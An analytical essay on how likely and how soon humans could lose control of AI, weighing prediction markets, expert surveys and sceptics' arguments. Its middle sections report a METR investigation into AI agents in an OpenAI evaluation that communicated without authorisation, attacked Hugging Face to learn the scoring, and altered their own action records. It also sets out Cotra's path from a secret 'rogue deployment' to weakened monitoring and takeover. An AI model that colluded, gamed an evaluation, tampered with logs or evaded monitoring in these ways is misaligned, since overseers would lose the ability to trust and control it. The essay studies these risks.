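Other questions use "loss of control" loosely. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, last updated in June 2026, lists a 21% chance that AI will do more than $100 million of damage through loss of control by the end of 2026, and a 21% chance that "rogue AI" will emerge before 2031. A strict loss of control can't be as likely in six months as in nearly five years, so either the two questions mean different things or the forecasters contradict each other.

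The definition in Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* explains much of this. It includes AI systems that operate in ways their developers didn't intend, even if people can easily stop them. An AI wrote the definition, and the probability stood at 25% after 26 people had bet play money on the question. A stricter Manifold question, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, is about when a rogue AI will have killed a million people. Traders put only 22% on "never", but there were just eight of them, also betting play money, so their forecast is not a useful guide to when that might happen.

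### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation found a way to communicate that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the evaluation would be scored. Some agents also altered parts of the records of their own actions, though the investigators saw only small changes. OpenAI has described earlier incidents during training and a later breach of its own systems, which METR did not investigate.

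METR's report also has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about one week of activity. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which often make mistakes, and they lacked data on a small part of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the company removed nothing important beyond what the report notes.

The incident makes it more believable that capable systems would also act against human control. Some of today's agents will evidently already cooperate on a forbidden attack and hide some of what they do, even if nobody has asked them to.

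We can infer much less from this incident about when humans could lose control. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their deception was aimed at an automated scorer. Activity fell after many of their runs ended, but METR doesn't know why so many ended when they did, so we can't tell how quickly people could stop agents that were trying to keep going. We also can't estimate a useful rate from one event. With one such incident in a year, the long-run average could plausibly be anything from one in forty years to more than five a year. Even a precise rate would be a rate of contained incidents, not of permanent losses of control.

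Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a much stronger conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, where she writes only for herself. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the misbehaviour researchers knew about six months earlier to an AI takeover. She also expects that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the best agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company secretly and without permission.

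That date is for an ability, and Cotra doesn't forecast a takeover in six months. In the path she describes, the hidden agents would then have to weaken the company's monitoring, bring newer models over to their side and gradually gain control of AI development. Governments and armed forces would also have to become dependent on these systems. Each step could fail or take years.

"Halfway" is also hard to interpret, because nobody has measured the whole distance. One reader of her post thought that most ways of seizing power would still be unavailable in six months. Another suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and that they communicated and hid information because it helped them do so. That might make the behaviour easier to correct, but agents can undermine human control without being hostile to it.

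Cotra lists five things she was wrong about when she began, including how many agents took part and how much they helped one another. She has forecast AI for years, yet she had underestimated how badly current agents behave, as well as how fast they improve. She had not written down probabilities in advance, so we have only her report that she was surprised, which can't be scored as a forecast. But it suggests that people could underestimate how badly AI behaves as well as how capable it is.

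According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether a developer's fixes address the causes. The answers would help estimate the yearly risk. If a particular training run caused the behaviour and developers can fix it, the incident could leave people safer. If the same behaviour returns after each fix, the yearly risk is probably higher than Gustav thinks.

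### The case against the inference

Some sceptics accept that AI test scores have risen quickly but doubt that the scores are much help in predicting AI's effects in the world. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance of human–machine parity before 2040. They agree with the forecast, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. But they think we can't even use exam results to predict whether AI will replace workers.

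If AI's performance on real work trails its test scores by a steady couple of years, the danger is delayed but only slightly reduced. In the simple model, with a 2% yearly risk once capable AI arrives, a delay from 2030 to 2032 lowers the risk by 2050 from 33% to about 30%. The delay matters far more if the gap between tests and real work keeps growing. Some dangerous abilities have already moved beyond tests, since the July attack took place on a real company's systems.

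The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow into unlimited power. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems better than others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though size has many dimensions, and that newer AI models are better than older ones at almost everything. He cites research finding that one common factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores.

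That is a good reason to expect a model that improves at mathematics to improve at other tests too. It doesn't show how much a smarter system could do without access to money, machines or new experimental results. Pinker's point about experiments is therefore a better argument for a delay between capability and loss of control than for a limit on capability.

Another objection is that institutions react to warnings. In the ninth LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to require protection before one could kill a tenth of humanity. On 12 June, soon after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. (Anthropic had already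 released them, so this didn't count as a restriction on their release.)

If people respond quickly to capable AI, the date it arrives could matter much less. Suppose the yearly risk of losing control is 2% for the first five years after AI becomes capable, and new safeguards then cut it to 0.1%. The total risk by 2050 is 11% if capable AI arrives in 2030 and 10% if it arrives in 2040. A ten-year error in the date barely changes the risk by 2050, although it does change when the five dangerous years begin.

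Safeguards might not come that quickly. The same median expert gave a one-in-four chance that none of those governments would restrict a release by 2034. Cotra doubts that the world will get another warning as clear as the July attack, because future agents may hide their actions better and companies may cover up problems. If she is right, institutions that wait for another clear warning could act too late.

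Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that governments shouldn't use probabilities of existential catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact from physics and thousands of smaller impacts. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the forecasts as guesses. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) did collect past events that might be comparable, but he concedes that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

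*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Veeramony and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. *Prioritizing risks from AI* reports that, for 18 of these risks, the experts saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts gave one of the five highest figures, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

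If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. The risks overlap, so the real total would be lower. But the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 16% chance of a catastrophe by 2031, even though 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage would be enough to count as one. Harm that can't be counted in deaths or dollars may explain some of the difference. Even so, expert surveys could support very different values for the yearly risk in the simple model.

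Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that selection inflates the estimates, partly because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. The five Samotsvety members less involved in that movement gave a lower takeover estimate, which fits this explanation, but five people are too few to confirm it.

They argue less convincingly that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end, because some scoring rules very heavily penalize giving almost no chance to something that then happens. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 1%, the average is about 0.5%. That is close to the higher end, but it is also the correct probability given her beliefs, so the scoring rule hasn't distorted her answer.

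A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary or likely to increase the danger. They recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That principle is about when governments may act, and it doesn't imply that the risk is low.

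Another reader pointed out that an AI forecast depends on what people do about the danger. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, but there is no clear way to estimate the equivalent risk from AI, because companies already try to make AI controllable for customers who want products that follow instructions. A frightening forecast may also lead people to work harder on safety. If humans never lose control of AI, it will therefore be hard to tell whether the most worried forecasters overestimated the danger or helped to prevent it.
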